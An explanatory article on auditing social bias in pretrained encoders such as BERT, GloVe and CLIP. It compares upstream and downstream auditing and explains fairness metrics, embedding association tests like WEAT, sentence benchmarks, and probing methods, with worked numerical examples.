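# Auditing social bias in pretrained representations that many models share

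## The shared representation and the case for auditing it

Auditing a pretrained representation for social bias means measuring how a widely shared AI model encodes different groups of people, before anyone has built a particular product on it. The practice exists because developers rarely train a language or vision system from scratch. They take a large model that another organisation has trained on general data and adapt it to a narrower task. If the large model associates women with nursing or Muslims with violence, every system built on it might do the same. The association might also disappear during adaptation, since each developer adds data and makes their own design choices. An auditor with limited time should therefore decide where to look based on how much of the bias remains after adaptation.

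Researchers have worried about social bias in shared representations for a decade but have not resolved it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the sources and effects of bias in training data, shared models and applications as "poorly understood".

### How one model becomes many systems

The first stage, pretraining, uses a lot of text and almost no human labelling. Google trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, by removing words from ordinary sentences and adjusting the network's weights until it filled the gaps well. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts". To do this, the network has to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, 768 of them in the smaller version of BERT. This list is the pretrained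 representation, or embedding, and the network that computes it is the encoder. Older embeddings gave every word one fixed list, but encoders of BERT's generation also use the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan (Schneider, 2022, *Foundation models in brief*).

Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They observed in 2021 that nearly all the best language systems were adapted from a few such models, and that Google's search engine already used BERT as one of its signals. Schneider expected AI developers to divide accordingly into providers, who supply shared models, and adapters, who build on them. The provider's model is upstream, and whatever an adapter builds from it is downstream.

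Suppose that three firms download the same text encoder.

A recruitment firm wants to rank résumés. It runs several thousand old résumés through the encoder, keeps the embeddings, and trains a head, which is a small model, perhaps a single layer, that turns each embedding into a score. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, so a given résumé gets the same embedding here as in any other system that freezes this encoder. The embedding is the head's only input, but the head's training data determine which numbers in the embedding raise or lower the score.

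A discussion forum wants a toxicity filter and has a hundred thousand comments that moderators have labelled. Its engineers also attach a head, but they fine-tune the encoder, which means that training adjusts the encoder's weights as well. Training starts from the pretrained weights and may change any weight in the network, though some may barely move. By the end, the encoder may represent "I am a Muslim" with quite different numbers than it did before.

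The third firm runs a search engine and trains no models. It prompts an existing model by putting a written instruction, such as "find pages that answer this question", in front of each query, then ranks pages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the wording of the instruction affects the query's embedding because the instruction is part of the input. Prompting matters even more for models that generate text, such as GPT-3, which take a description of a task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and continue the text.

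Some methods fall between prompting and full fine-tuning. They freeze most of the network and train a small number of added or selected weights. Bommasani and colleagues report that these methods sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousand times fewer parameters. The choice usually depends on memory, labelled data and access to the model. If the provider offers only an interface that returns outputs, its customers can prompt the model but cannot fine-tune it in full.

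The routes differ in whether the auditor examines the same encoder that the application runs. The résumé ranker and the search engine run the audited encoder, while the toxicity filter runs one derived from it.

### Bias, harm and the measures of both

Here, "bias" means social bias rather than any of the word's many meanings in statistics. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, that stems from long-standing imbalances of power in society. It defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait such as age, race, religion or disability.

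In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) describe two forms the harm can take. Allocational (or allocative) harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when a résumé ranker passes over qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. A search engine that returns sexualised results for innocent queries about Black women causes representational harm even if nobody loses a job as a result. Each kind of harm can contribute to the other. For example, a demeaning portrayal may later influence a hiring decision.

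Another distinction is where bias is measured. Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model before adaptation, while extrinsic bias is bias in what a downstream system does. Gallegos and colleagues point out that some writers use "intrinsic" for anything measured in the embedding space, whether before or after fine-tuning. The definition by stage is the one that matters for deciding where to audit.

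Extrinsic bias is the easier of the two to pin down, because a finished system makes decisions that an auditor can count. Most measures have the same general form. Choose some statistic $M$, compute it for each group, and require that

$$|M(G) - M(G')| \le \epsilon$$

for every pair of groups $G$ and $G'$, with a small tolerance $\epsilon$. The choice of $M$ is a value judgement. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give precise definitions of the usual candidates. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the system's decision, $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the group. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive decisions:

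$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1\}$$

Equalised odds asks for equal rates among people whose true outcome is the same:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this compares true positive rates, the share of qualified applicants whom the ranker shortlists. For $y=0$, it compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified applicants whom the ranker shortlists. The differences in these rates between groups are the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

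The table below applies these measures to an imaginary résumé ranker. The error rates come from a worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), which compares such measures. The head counts are invented to fit those rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 28 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 12 | 24 |
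| Shortlisting rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |

The ranker satisfies demographic parity exactly, with forty people from each group on the shortlist, but it is useless for group B, where qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted. The true positive rate gap is 30 percentage points and the false positive rate gap is 20. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the totals match. They add that a perfect system can fail demographic parity. If 60 people in group A and 40 in group B were qualified, a ranker that shortlisted exactly those people would fail it but satisfy equalised odds.

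Which gap matters depends on the application. A hiring system does harm mainly by missing qualified people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) explain that both kinds of error do harm in a toxicity filter, because false positives censor harmless speech and false negatives leave abuse in place.

All of these measures require the system's decision and the person's group, and equalised odds also requires the true outcome. A pretrained encoder that has not been adapted to a task makes no decisions. It outputs only an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, which cannot be compared with a true outcome. An upstream audit therefore has to use a proxy, such as how close the embeddings of women's names are to those of certain occupations, and the proxy may not track the gaps in the table.

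### Reasons to audit upstream

The best-known argument for auditing the shared model comes from Bommasani and colleagues. The same foundation model serves many applications, so its faults can reach all of them. The model does the "heavy-lifting" in each application, and developers generally intend adaptation to add little to what it already contains. On these grounds, Bommasani and colleagues forecast (their word is "anticipate") that the model's internal properties will largely determine the harms people experience.

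The argument depends mainly on the premise that adaptation is light, so that the pretrained model largely determines how each downstream model behaves. Sharing means that a bias could affect many models, but it doesn't show that the bias affects any of them. Adaptation can also need little compute and storage and still have a large effect on behaviour. For example, a head with only a few thousand weights determines which features of a résumé count in an applicant's favour.

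There are also practical reasons to audit the shared encoder. If two hundred firms use it, one audit of the encoder ought to cost less than two hundred audits of their products. This is arithmetic rather than a finding about actual audit costs, and it holds only if the one audit can replace the others. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reducing bias separately for each task can require new fairness metrics, fresh annotation (marking which comments are in African-American English, for instance) and the collection of users' demographic data. Many developers who fine-tune models can do none of this. Jin and colleagues are writing about mitigation, but measuring bias is difficult for much the same reason. For example, a forum operator who does not know which commenters are Black cannot compute a false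 positive rate for Black commenters.

A provider who fixes a fault in the shared model could also, in principle, fix it for everyone who uses the model, including small firms that would never have looked for the fault. But complaints tend to go to application developers, and in 2021 Bommasani and colleagues found no established mechanism for passing them on to the provider of the underlying model.

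Some researchers would audit pretrained models even if the models' biases never reached downstream applications. Blodgett and colleagues urge the field to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, whether or not they lead to a lost job or a refused loan. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, likewise hold that a language model's intrinsic biases do harm before any application exists. Bommasani and colleagues disagree. They consider intrinsic bias latent, with harm occurring only once someone adapts the model and applies it. The case for harm before adaptation is strong when the public can type a question into a pretrained model and read a demeaning answer, but much weaker for an encoder that outputs a list of numbers nobody reads.

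### Reasons to audit each system

The opposing case starts from the fact that harm happens to particular people in a particular use. Suppose that an encoder represents whether a text is in African-American English. The same property could help a search engine understand its users or lead a toxicity filter to flag their ordinary speech. An auditor who sees only the encoder cannot tell which error will matter, to whom, or whether a human reviewer will check the output before anyone acts on it. Bommasani and colleagues largely concede this. They say a recurring theme of their work is that the social impact of specific systems with specific users is easier to reason about than that of a foundation model, and they accept that checking whether an upstream repair has reduced harm requires downstream observations.

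Fine-tuning on a hundred thousand labelled comments can also override much of what the model learned earlier, or add bias that was never in it. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets with features of African-American English as offensive significantly less often when researchers had primed them to think about dialect. If the forum's moderators labelled comments without that priming, the filter may learn their misjudgements, and even the most thorough audit of the encoder would miss them.

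When the upstream approach took hold, there was little evidence that it reduced harm in applications. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, of which 54 dealt with embeddings, the most of any topic. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one in six papers linked a representational harm, such as stereotyping, to a later allocational harm, usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Many of these used the hypothetical effect to justify their focus even when they had not measured it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no research confirming that removing bias from embeddings reduces bias in applications. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a thesis from the University of Edinburgh, adds that many studies test fairness at only one of a language system's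 several components and training stages. This criticism also applies to auditors of finished products who never investigate where a gap came from.

The disagreement rests on a factual question that Bommasani and colleagues raise in a passage on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Many adapted models come from one foundation model, and nobody knew how far they shared the same internal mechanisms. An investigator can learn about the mechanisms they all share by studying the foundation model, but has to examine each adapted model separately for those they don't.

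### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues turned the upstream view into a testable claim, which they named the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that a pretrained model's "stereotypes and other biased associations" survive fine-tuning and pass into downstream tasks, where they can cause further harms specific to each task. They also state a weaker version, which they credit to Bommasani and colleagues, that downstream harms are "at least mostly determined by the pre-trained model".

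The weaker version is still a substantial claim, but only the strong version specifies what carries over from the pretrained model. If the encoder associates surgeons with men and this association carries over, the résumé ranker should miss women surgeons in particular, and weakening the association in the encoder should narrow the gap between women and men. Under the strong version, Steed and colleagues also expect upstream bias to predict downstream bias, and to do so better than bias in the task data does. The weaker version leaves open how the pretrained model causes harm. For example, the model might encode some groups' writing poorly without containing any stereotype about them.

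A correlation between the scores for several associations in the encoder and the matching gaps downstream is weak evidence that the ranker inherited its bias from the encoder. Either version of the claim predicts this correlation, but it would also appear if the ranker had learned its bias entirely from its own training data. The web pages used to train the encoder and the biographies used to train the ranker come from the same society, and both contain more male surgeons than female ones.

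Intervention gives a clearer answer. An experimenter can change the association in the encoder, keep the task data fixed, adapt the model as before, and measure the gap again. This supports the strong version if the gap moves with the association and weakens it if the gap stays the same. To test the weaker version, the experimenter can replace the whole encoder with a differently pretrained one, or with an untrained network, and compare the effect with that of replacing the task data. The weaker version fails if most of the change comes from the data. If removing the stereotype did nothing but replacing the encoder had a large effect, that would count against the strong version and in favour of the weaker one. Steed and colleagues ran interventions of this sort on fine-tuned models.

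Whether bias transfers may also depend on how the model is adapted. Steed and colleagues stated the hypothesis for fine-tuning, which can change the model's weights, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, extends it to prompting, which leaves them fixed. The same encoder could pass its bias to the search engine but not to the toxicity filter.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the upstream score falls but the downstream gap does not, the bias may not have transferred to the ranker, or the score may never have measured the part of the representation that the ranker uses.

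## Measuring stereotypes by the distance between embeddings

Most bias scores for pretrained representations rest on one calculation, the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Picture each embedding as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6, and tripling the first to (3, 0) doesn't change it. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

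Training gives words that appear in similar contexts vectors separated by small angles, so "physician" ends up near "surgeon". The cosine of the angle between two vectors is hard to interpret by itself. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concede in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that distances between word embeddings "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". Bias tests therefore compare one cosine with another. "Nurse" lies fairly close to both "woman" and "man", since all three words refer to people. An auditor checks whether it is closer to one than to the other.

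### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles that represents each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. The words in a pair differ in more than gender ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation, for example), so the ten resulting vectors are not parallel. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, $g$.

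On the simple line from "he" to "she", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro and skipper were at the male end. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and their ratings correlated with its position on the line at 0.51. The occupations fell in a similar order (a correlation of 0.81) in GloVe, a word embedding trained by a different method on web pages, so the pattern was not specific to the Google News embedding.

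To summarise a whole embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

With $c=1$, each word counts in proportion to how far it leans either way. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted as showing that many occupations have a substantial gender component. For comparison, a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05 if words pointed evenly in all directions, which they don't in real embeddings. With $c=0$, any lean counts in full, which suits cases where even a slight preference between two candidates would be unacceptable. Bolukbasi and colleagues also edited the embedding by removing the component along $g$ from words that should be neutral.

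The approach works for gender because English has so many matched pairs like "mother" and "father". Race and religion have no comparable supply.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Implicit Association Test, from psychology, needs only lists of example words. People sort the words as fast as they can, and most are much quicker when flowers are grouped with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. The difference in reaction time measures the association. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings.

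WEAT takes four lists. The two target lists, $X$ and $Y$, might be technical jobs and caring jobs, and the two attribute lists, $A$ and $B$, might be words for men and words for women. Each target word $w$ gets an association score, which is its average cosine with the words in $A$ minus its average cosine with the words in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

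The score is positive when the job lies closer to the men's words. (Some later papers print a maximum in place of each average, which would let one attribute word settle the score.) The effect size compares the two target lists:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average association scores of the words in each target list, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.

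Suppose that "programmer" scores 0.20, "engineer" 0.10, "nurse" −0.15 and "childminder" −0.05. The technical jobs average 0.15 and the caring jobs −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.16, so the effect size is about 1.6. Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large, but WEAT's effect size also has a maximum. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it at 2, because the population standard deviation of two equally long lists combined is at least half the difference between their means. The sample standard deviation is larger, which lowers the maximum to about 1.73 for four words, so 1.6 is close to the highest possible value.

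A permutation test splits the target words into two equal lists in every possible way. The p-value is the fraction of splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The four words in the example can be split in only six ways, so the p-value can't be lower than one in six, however stereotyped the embedding is. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 possible splits.

If every association score shrinks tenfold, to 0.020, 0.010, −0.015 and −0.005, the difference of means drops to 0.025 and the standard deviation to about 0.0156. The effect size is still 1.6, and the p-value is also unchanged. An auditor who reports only $d$ would miss the tenfold reduction in the association. An encoder that scores 1.6 therefore need not have stronger associations than one that scores 0.8. Its gap between the two lists is larger relative to the spread of their scores, but the gap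 itself may be tiny.

The remedy is to report the plain difference of means as well, though how much a small difference matters depends on the application. A prediction head trained on the embeddings can learn large weights that amplify a small difference, whereas a system that ranks by raw cosine similarity leaves it unchanged.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change $d$ either. If all four scores rise by 0.20, every job, including nursing, lies closer to the men's words, but the effect size is still 1.6. WEAT shows that technical jobs lean towards men *more than* caring jobs do, but not that caring jobs lean towards women. An auditor who wants to claim that has to look at the individual scores.

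Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, and all ten showed associations in the same direction that psychologists had found in people. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words ($d=1.50$), European-American names were closer than African-American names to pleasant words (1.41), and male names were closer than female names to career words as opposed to family words (1.81). They also tested names from a field experiment that sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and the embedding test on those names gave an effect size of 1.50. The parallel is suggestive, but the embedding test measures closeness to words like "joy", not hiring decisions.

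The best evidence that these cosines measure something real came from a companion test of 50 occupation words. The strength of each word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of American workers in that occupation who were women. This result makes the measure more credible but harder to interpret, because the same number could reflect a prejudice or an accurate record of who does which job.

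### Sentences, contexts and images

WEAT needs one fixed embedding per word, which encoders like BERT do not provide. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", then applied the WEAT formula to the embeddings of the whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and ran it on seven encoders. Using sentences also let them test stereotypes that single words capture badly, such as the "angry Black woman" stereotype.

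The older encoders showed most of the biases, and BERT showed few. May and colleagues did not conclude that BERT was less biased, arguing that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot establish that there is none. The results were also suspiciously inconsistent between two similar tests, one pairing men and women with maths and art, the other with science and art. BERT's p-value was 0.00001 on the maths test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, another language model of the period, the p-values were 0.89 on maths and 0.0001 on science. The scores probably depend on the particular words and templates, since it is hard to believe that one encoder has a stereotype about maths but not science while the other has the reverse. May and colleagues also suspected that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for encoders of this type.

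If templates are the trouble, one answer is to use sentences that people have really written. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, collected sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, CEAT, picks a random sentence for each test word, takes the word's embedding in that sentence, computes a WEAT effect size, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then pools the results by a method from medical meta-analysis:

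$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the effect size of sample $i$ and the weight $v_i$ is smaller for noisier samples.

Every pooled effect was statistically significant in all four language models tested, but with 10,000 samples almost any average other than zero will be. The spread of the effects is more informative. The same bias varied greatly from one set of contexts to another, and some pooled effects ran against the stereotype. In a test comparing Mexican-American women with European-American men, the pooled effect was 1.51 in ELMo, an older language model, and −0.32 in GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan showed how much wording matters by having BERT fill gaps in sentences. BERT supplied "science" for what men "excel in" and "sports" for what women "excel in", but "wit" for what either a man or a woman "is known for".

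Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the test to images by replacing word lists with sets of photographs. A sunset stood for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant". They tested two encoders, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both pretrained without labels on 1.2 million web images. At least one encoder matched the human result in 8 of 15 tests. Both encoders placed White people closer to tools and Black people closer to weapons. The seven tests in which neither encoder matched the human result used only four to nine pictures per group, so they may reflect a shortage of pictures rather than an absence of bias. When Steed and Caliskan randomly shuffled the flower and insect pictures 1,000 times, 1.2% of the shuffles produced a false positive at the 0.01 level, close to the expected 1%.

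The table shows three associations. Bold marks the results that the researchers counted as significant. Because of the scaling problem, comparing signs and significance across columns is safer than comparing sizes.

| Association | GloVe, words (Caliskan and colleagues) | BERT, sentences (May and colleagues) | iGPT, images (Steed and Caliskan) | SimCLRv2, images (Steed and Caliskan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
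| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | **1.50** | **0.62** | **0.34** | **1.69** |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | **1.41** | 0.05 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Men and career, women and family | **1.81** | 0.08 | **0.62** | **0.74** |

Only the harmless association about flowers appears in all four columns. An auditor who ran only one test on race would have reached opposite conclusions about GloVe and BERT, and could not have told whether the difference came from the encoders or the tests.

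In iGPT's embeddings, light-skinned faces were closer than dark-skinned ones to pleasant images, with an effect size of 1.26. But *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) traced a substantial part of such associations in the early layers of image encoders, including those for skin tone and weight, to low-level features such as pixel brightness. Comparing light and dark faces with sunsets and morgues may therefore partly measure the similarity between bright pictures and between dark ones. Steed and Caliskan mostly chose pictures of people and objects against plain backgrounds, which helps with stray lighting but cannot separate skin tone from brightness.

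Researchers still use these tests at scale. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 of them on 131 versions of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They replaced the old attribute lists with words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by only 5% across all 26 tests, but by a third in the text-only tests, which suggests that much of the earlier variation in those tests came from the choice of words.

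### Tests that use a model's predictions

A masked language model assigns a probability to every word that could fill a blank, so an auditor can use these probabilities instead of cosine similarities to measure bias. Given "___ is a doctor", BERT assigns "He" a probability of 0.615. This alone isn't evidence of a stereotype about doctors, because "he" is more common than "she" in general.

Kurita and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this by ranking pronouns against their own baselines. Let $p$ be a pronoun's probability in the sentence and $p^0$ its probability when the profession is hidden too. The score is

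$$\log\frac{p_{he}}{p^0_{he}}-\log\frac{p_{she}}{p^0_{she}}$$

As an invented example, suppose "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in the sentence about the doctor, and 0.5 and 0.25 when the job is hidden. The odds favour "he" by three to one with the job shown and two to one with it hidden, so mentioning the job raises the odds by a factor of 1.5 and the score is about 0.41. A score of zero would mean that mentioning the job did not change the odds.

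Two widely used collections compare whole sentences instead. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), reports that both use sentences written by crowd workers. StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, covers gender, profession, race and religion. Its score combines how often a model ranks a stereotype above its opposite with how often it ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. The second part prevents a model with no grasp of language from scoring well by choosing at random.

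CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, covers nine attributes with pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The women were bad at maths" and "The men were bad at maths". The tester hides each shared word in turn, records the log probability that the model gives it, and adds these up for each sentence. The total leaves out the words that differ, so a sentence doesn't score higher just because the model gives "men" a higher probability than "women". The model favours the sentence with the higher total, and a model with no overall leaning would favour the stereotype in about half the pairs.

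Tests that have the model fill in a hidden word avoid the doubts about cosine similarity, but they measure something further from what most adapters use. The head of a résumé ranker, for example, takes the embedding as input and never fills in a missing word. Kaneko and Bollegala, whose work the survey covers, object to these tests because downstream applications do not use the mask token that stands in for the hidden word.

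### Objections and replies

The most persistent complaint about these measures is that they depend on word lists. Delobelle and colleagues compared many of them and found that they often disagreed, and that their results depended heavily on the templates, the word lists and how the embedding was extracted. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing applications for bias instead.

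Word frequency can make a list misleading. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that WEAT scores correlated with regional differences in hostility towards Black people. However, how often Black names occurred in the text relative to White names explained all of these correlations, which weakens them as evidence for the test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

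Translating a word list shows how much cultural knowledge it contains. A literal Spanish version of WEAT kept the name "Amy", which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note is uncommon among Spanish speakers and sounds upper-class. Worse, nearly all the Spanish nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *escultura*), and words that share a grammatical gender have closer embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite much of the test.

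Defenders of association tests can partly answer the objection that scores depend on the choice of words and templates. Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from published psychology experiments, so they could not have picked words to get a result. CEAT replaces a handful of templates with thousands of real sentences, and Ghate and colleagues' rated words reduce noise. But none of these methods ensures that a score holds for other word lists. If a bias appears with one reasonable list and vanishes with another, the auditor has learned something about those words but not much about the group. An audit should at least run several lists and publish the spread of scores.

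The sentence collections have a more basic fault. Delobelle and colleagues report that in 2021 Blodgett and colleagues pointed out many ambiguities, unstated assumptions and errors in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A pair tests for a stereotype only if one sentence expresses a stereotype that people really hold and the other differs in nothing else. If a pair fails either condition, the model's preference doesn't measure bias, and a percentage taken over good and bad pairs together is hard to interpret. Better scoring, such as Kaneko and Bollegala's improved formula, doesn't fix this because it uses the same sentences. Someone would have to check and rewrite the pairs, which is possible because the method of comparing probabilities doesn't depend on these particular collections.

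In 2020, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues called on researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, to whom and in what way. Even a perfectly reliable score, such as an effect size of 1.6 for jobs and gender, would not provide this information. Researchers have been slow to respond. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from the previous ten years and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical or mathematical one.

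The best reply is that a stereotyped representation can be a harm in itself, and association tests measure something close to stereotyping. This argument is strongest when a product's output is the similarity between embeddings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages that differ only in the name. Their embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine that used it would tend to rank John's page above Mary's. This would disadvantage women, whose pages would tend to appear lower. The search engine is hypothetical, but the example requires no speculation about what a later model might learn, because the cosine similarity between embeddings decides the ranking.

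The scaling problem is also different in search. If two pages differ only in the name, John ranks above Mary whether the gap in cosine is 0.1 or 0.01. If the pages also differ in content, a gap of 0.01 will rarely change the order. An auditor can find out which case applies by running real queries through the search firm's own encoder against pages with the names swapped. The résumé ranker has a trained head between the cosine and the shortlist, so an auditor would need to test whether an association score predicts its errors.

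## Reading group membership out of a representation, and erasing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't need the hand-chosen word lists that association tests depend on. To find out whether the résumé firm's encoder represents applicants' sex, an auditor collects several thousand résumés from people of known sex, runs them through the encoder, and trains a probe to predict sex from the embeddings. If the probe also predicts well for new applicants, the embeddings contain information about sex.

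### Training and scoring a probe

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding $x$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until women's résumés tend to score high and men's low. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, much like the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but learned from labelled data rather than from ten pairs of words.

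Many auditors report the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers shorten it to AUC). It has a simple meaning. Draw one woman's résumé and one man's at random. The AUROC is the probability that the woman's scores higher, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[s(x_+)>s(x_-)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_+)=s(x_-)]$$

If two women score 0.9 and 0.6 and two men score 0.7 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the probe ranks nine pairs in ten correctly. AUROC differs from accuracy. If nine applicants in ten were men, a probe that always answered "man" would be 90% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

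A probe can score highly because of what it learned in training rather than because the encoder made the information easy to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an embedding preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They tested this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A linear probe on ELMo embeddings got 97.2% of real part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a layer of hidden units, got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones. The difference between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Cutting the MLP's hidden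 layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real tags.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for reading a probe's accuracy, but it can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective on random tags, although other tests suggested the opposite. The likely problem is the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels, since an embedding that identifies each word makes them easier to learn.

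In a bias audit, memorisation matters most when the same names appear in the training and test résumés. A flexible probe can then learn that Maria is a woman without learning anything more general, so the auditor should test on new names. How flexible the probe should be also depends on what the firm adapting the model will build. A linear probe is a fair stand-in for a linear head. If the firm plans to train an MLP on the embeddings, the auditor should try an MLP too, since the firm's model could learn whatever the probe learned.

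### Decoding, use and harm

Suppose a probe recovers applicants' sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.95. This shows that sex can be decoded from the embeddings, but not that the résumé ranker uses it or that this use harms someone. The ranker's head might give no weight to the numbers the probe relies on. And a system can use group membership without doing harm, as a toxicity filter would if it recognised African-American English and stopped flagging harmless remarks in that dialect.

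In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from its representations. They deleted the directions in BERT's embeddings that linear probes used to read a property, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy when the words were visible to it (94.2%, up from 94.0%), and lowered it by less than a point when they were hidden. By contrast, deleting parts of speech, which a probe read with 92% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of deletion.

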